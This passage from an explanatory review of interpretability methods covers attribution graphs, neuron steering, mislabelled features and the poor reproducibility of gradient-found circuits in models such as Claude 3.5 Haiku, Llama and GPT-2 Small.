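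2. Add whatever the features failed to reproduce as a fixed correction at each layer and position, so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values for this prompt.

The only nonlinear step left is inside each feature, which stays off unless the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The effect of a source feature on a later feature is therefore the source's activation times a slope, as in gradient times input, but here the slope does not change as the source's activation changes.

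Suppose a feature receives 2 from one source and 3 from another, with a correction of −1. These three numbers fully account for its sum of 4. Doubling the first source's activation raises the sum to exactly 6. This linearity covers only the step from the sources to the sum. If the feature's threshold is 3, switching off the first source lowers the sum to 2, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation drops from 4 to 0.

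An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the output. Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with little influence. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and other nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then label features by hand and group similar ones.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 showed two main kinds of computation running in parallel. Some features used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5, while others estimated the answer's size. Features closer to the output combined these results to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, which is harder to explain this way.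 Scores for the two input numbers could not have shown this split.

### From Dallas to Austin in two models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to ask whether Claude 3.5 Haiku takes an intermediate step when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

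They tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the replacement should not produce California's capital if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

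Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training any replacement features. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons with high scores for the Dallas question. They selected 23 of these whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

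Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and in most of them it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

The agreement between the two studies suggests that the intermediate step is not just a product of Anthropic's learned features. The agreement is weaker evidence that the six groups are the right ones, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and they chose a steering strength for each group. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, according to its description.

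### What attribution graphs leave out

Fixing the attention weights makes the arithmetic exact, but the graph then shows what information moved between tokens, not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out the important step, that attention went to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

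The same problem affects a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that mark option B, but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

Other information is missing because the features are imperfect. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model ran without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. That set excluded tokens the original model predicted with high confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. In the graphs, the corrections appear as nodes that affect later features but have no inputs or meaning. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were corrections, so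 nobody could trace why the model refused.

The graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. A researcher studying a made-up answer needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them by default.

A replacement model that gives the right output may still reach it in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. In another test, they compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, but not accurate enough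 to replace them.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does.

Later research has concentrated on attention. If a query and a key are each a sum of features, their product is a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature. In the example above, a query feature for "the current word is Aunt" could pair with a key feature for "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 100 features on each side make 10,000 pairs.

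*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a small number of interpretable parts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B that replace attention as well as the feed-forward layers. The graphs also list the feature pairs that contribute to each attention feature's selection of a token. These methods help explain attention, but they don't fix the errors in the learned features.

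### Gradients, components, labels and interventions

The gradient is only one part of these explanations, and other choices often matter more. Gradients make it practical to score thousands of components, and the backward rule can affect the results, as RelP's results on large components and single neurons show. But on MIB, plain gradients did as well as RelP, while the choice between components and connections changed the error by more than a factor of five. In the agreement task, using neuron activations instead of feed-forward outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

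Researchers disagree about whether learned features are worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found that their features beat neurons on every measure they used. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by activity rather than by attribution score. A highly active neuron may have no effect on the answer, so the comparison may have been unfair to neurons. Neither result shows which components are best for tracing a whole computation, because the agreement task tests only one narrow behaviour.

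Gradients and components explain a model only when we know what the components represent, and the labels people give them can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that seemed to represent "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern numerical colour codes. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

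To see how common the problem is, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely suppressing each one was to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446. Also adding the later features that each one connects to improved it to 0.355. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, but rankings based on the usual evidence for a label were little better than guessing for them.

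Neuron labels have similar problems. The automatic description of one of Llama's neurons includes "direct references to objects or concepts", but Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it and concluded that it responds to plural subjects.

Interventions are the strongest evidence in these studies because they test the original model, but they depend on the researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. Part of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because their method holds the layers within the chosen range at the values the intervention sets, so effects there have to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. They also choose labels and groups before measuring the effects,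 so they can't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

### Circuits that vary with prompts and settings

An intervention can show that a circuit matters without showing that another researcher would find the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether circuits found with gradient-based methods are reproducible in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model completes a range of years.

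Some of the variation has nothing to do with gradients. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections exactly in GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect typically varied across prompts by about half of its average. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but a small difference in score can still put a connection above or below the cutoff for inclusion.

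The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72, their overlap is 72/128, or 0.56. Circuits found from random resamples of the same prompts had an average overlap of 0.56, and circuits found from paraphrased prompts had an average of 0.80. These two averages are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement.

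Settings mattered even more in some cases. The table shows five of the seven circuits they found for the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. The overlap is with the median circuit of the seven, shown in the top row.

| Settings | Connections | Error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (embeddings), mean patching | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
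| EAP-IG (embeddings), values from paired prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| EAP, values from paired prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| EAP-IG (activations), values from paired prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG (embeddings), values from paired prompt, median score | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The circuit in the bottom row shares only three connections with the one in the top row, yet their errors are almost equal. Either several small circuits can do the task, or this measure of error is too coarse to tell good circuits from bad ones. In both cases, a low error is not a reason to call a circuit the model's mechanism.

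The results for IOI are less informative. The circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none explained the behaviour well enough for the differences between them to matter much. The overlap measure also gives minor and major connections equal weight, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that circuits that otherwise vary could share a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

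Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to remove one source of variation, the choice of paired prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over paraphrases of each prompt. It then looks for directions that the averaged gradients share. A part of the model scores highly if the gradients in its layer point the same way and the part accounts for a large share of their common directions. Gradients that point in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel.

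On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or beat EAP and its variants. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand. The method ranks components without paired prompts, although the test of that ranking still replaces activations with values from altered prompts. Averaging over paraphrases favours components that work the same way for every wording, so the method could miss one that the model uses only for a particular phrasing. For attention heads, it analyses the weights that determine what information a head moves, but not the query and key weights that determine which positions the head attends to.
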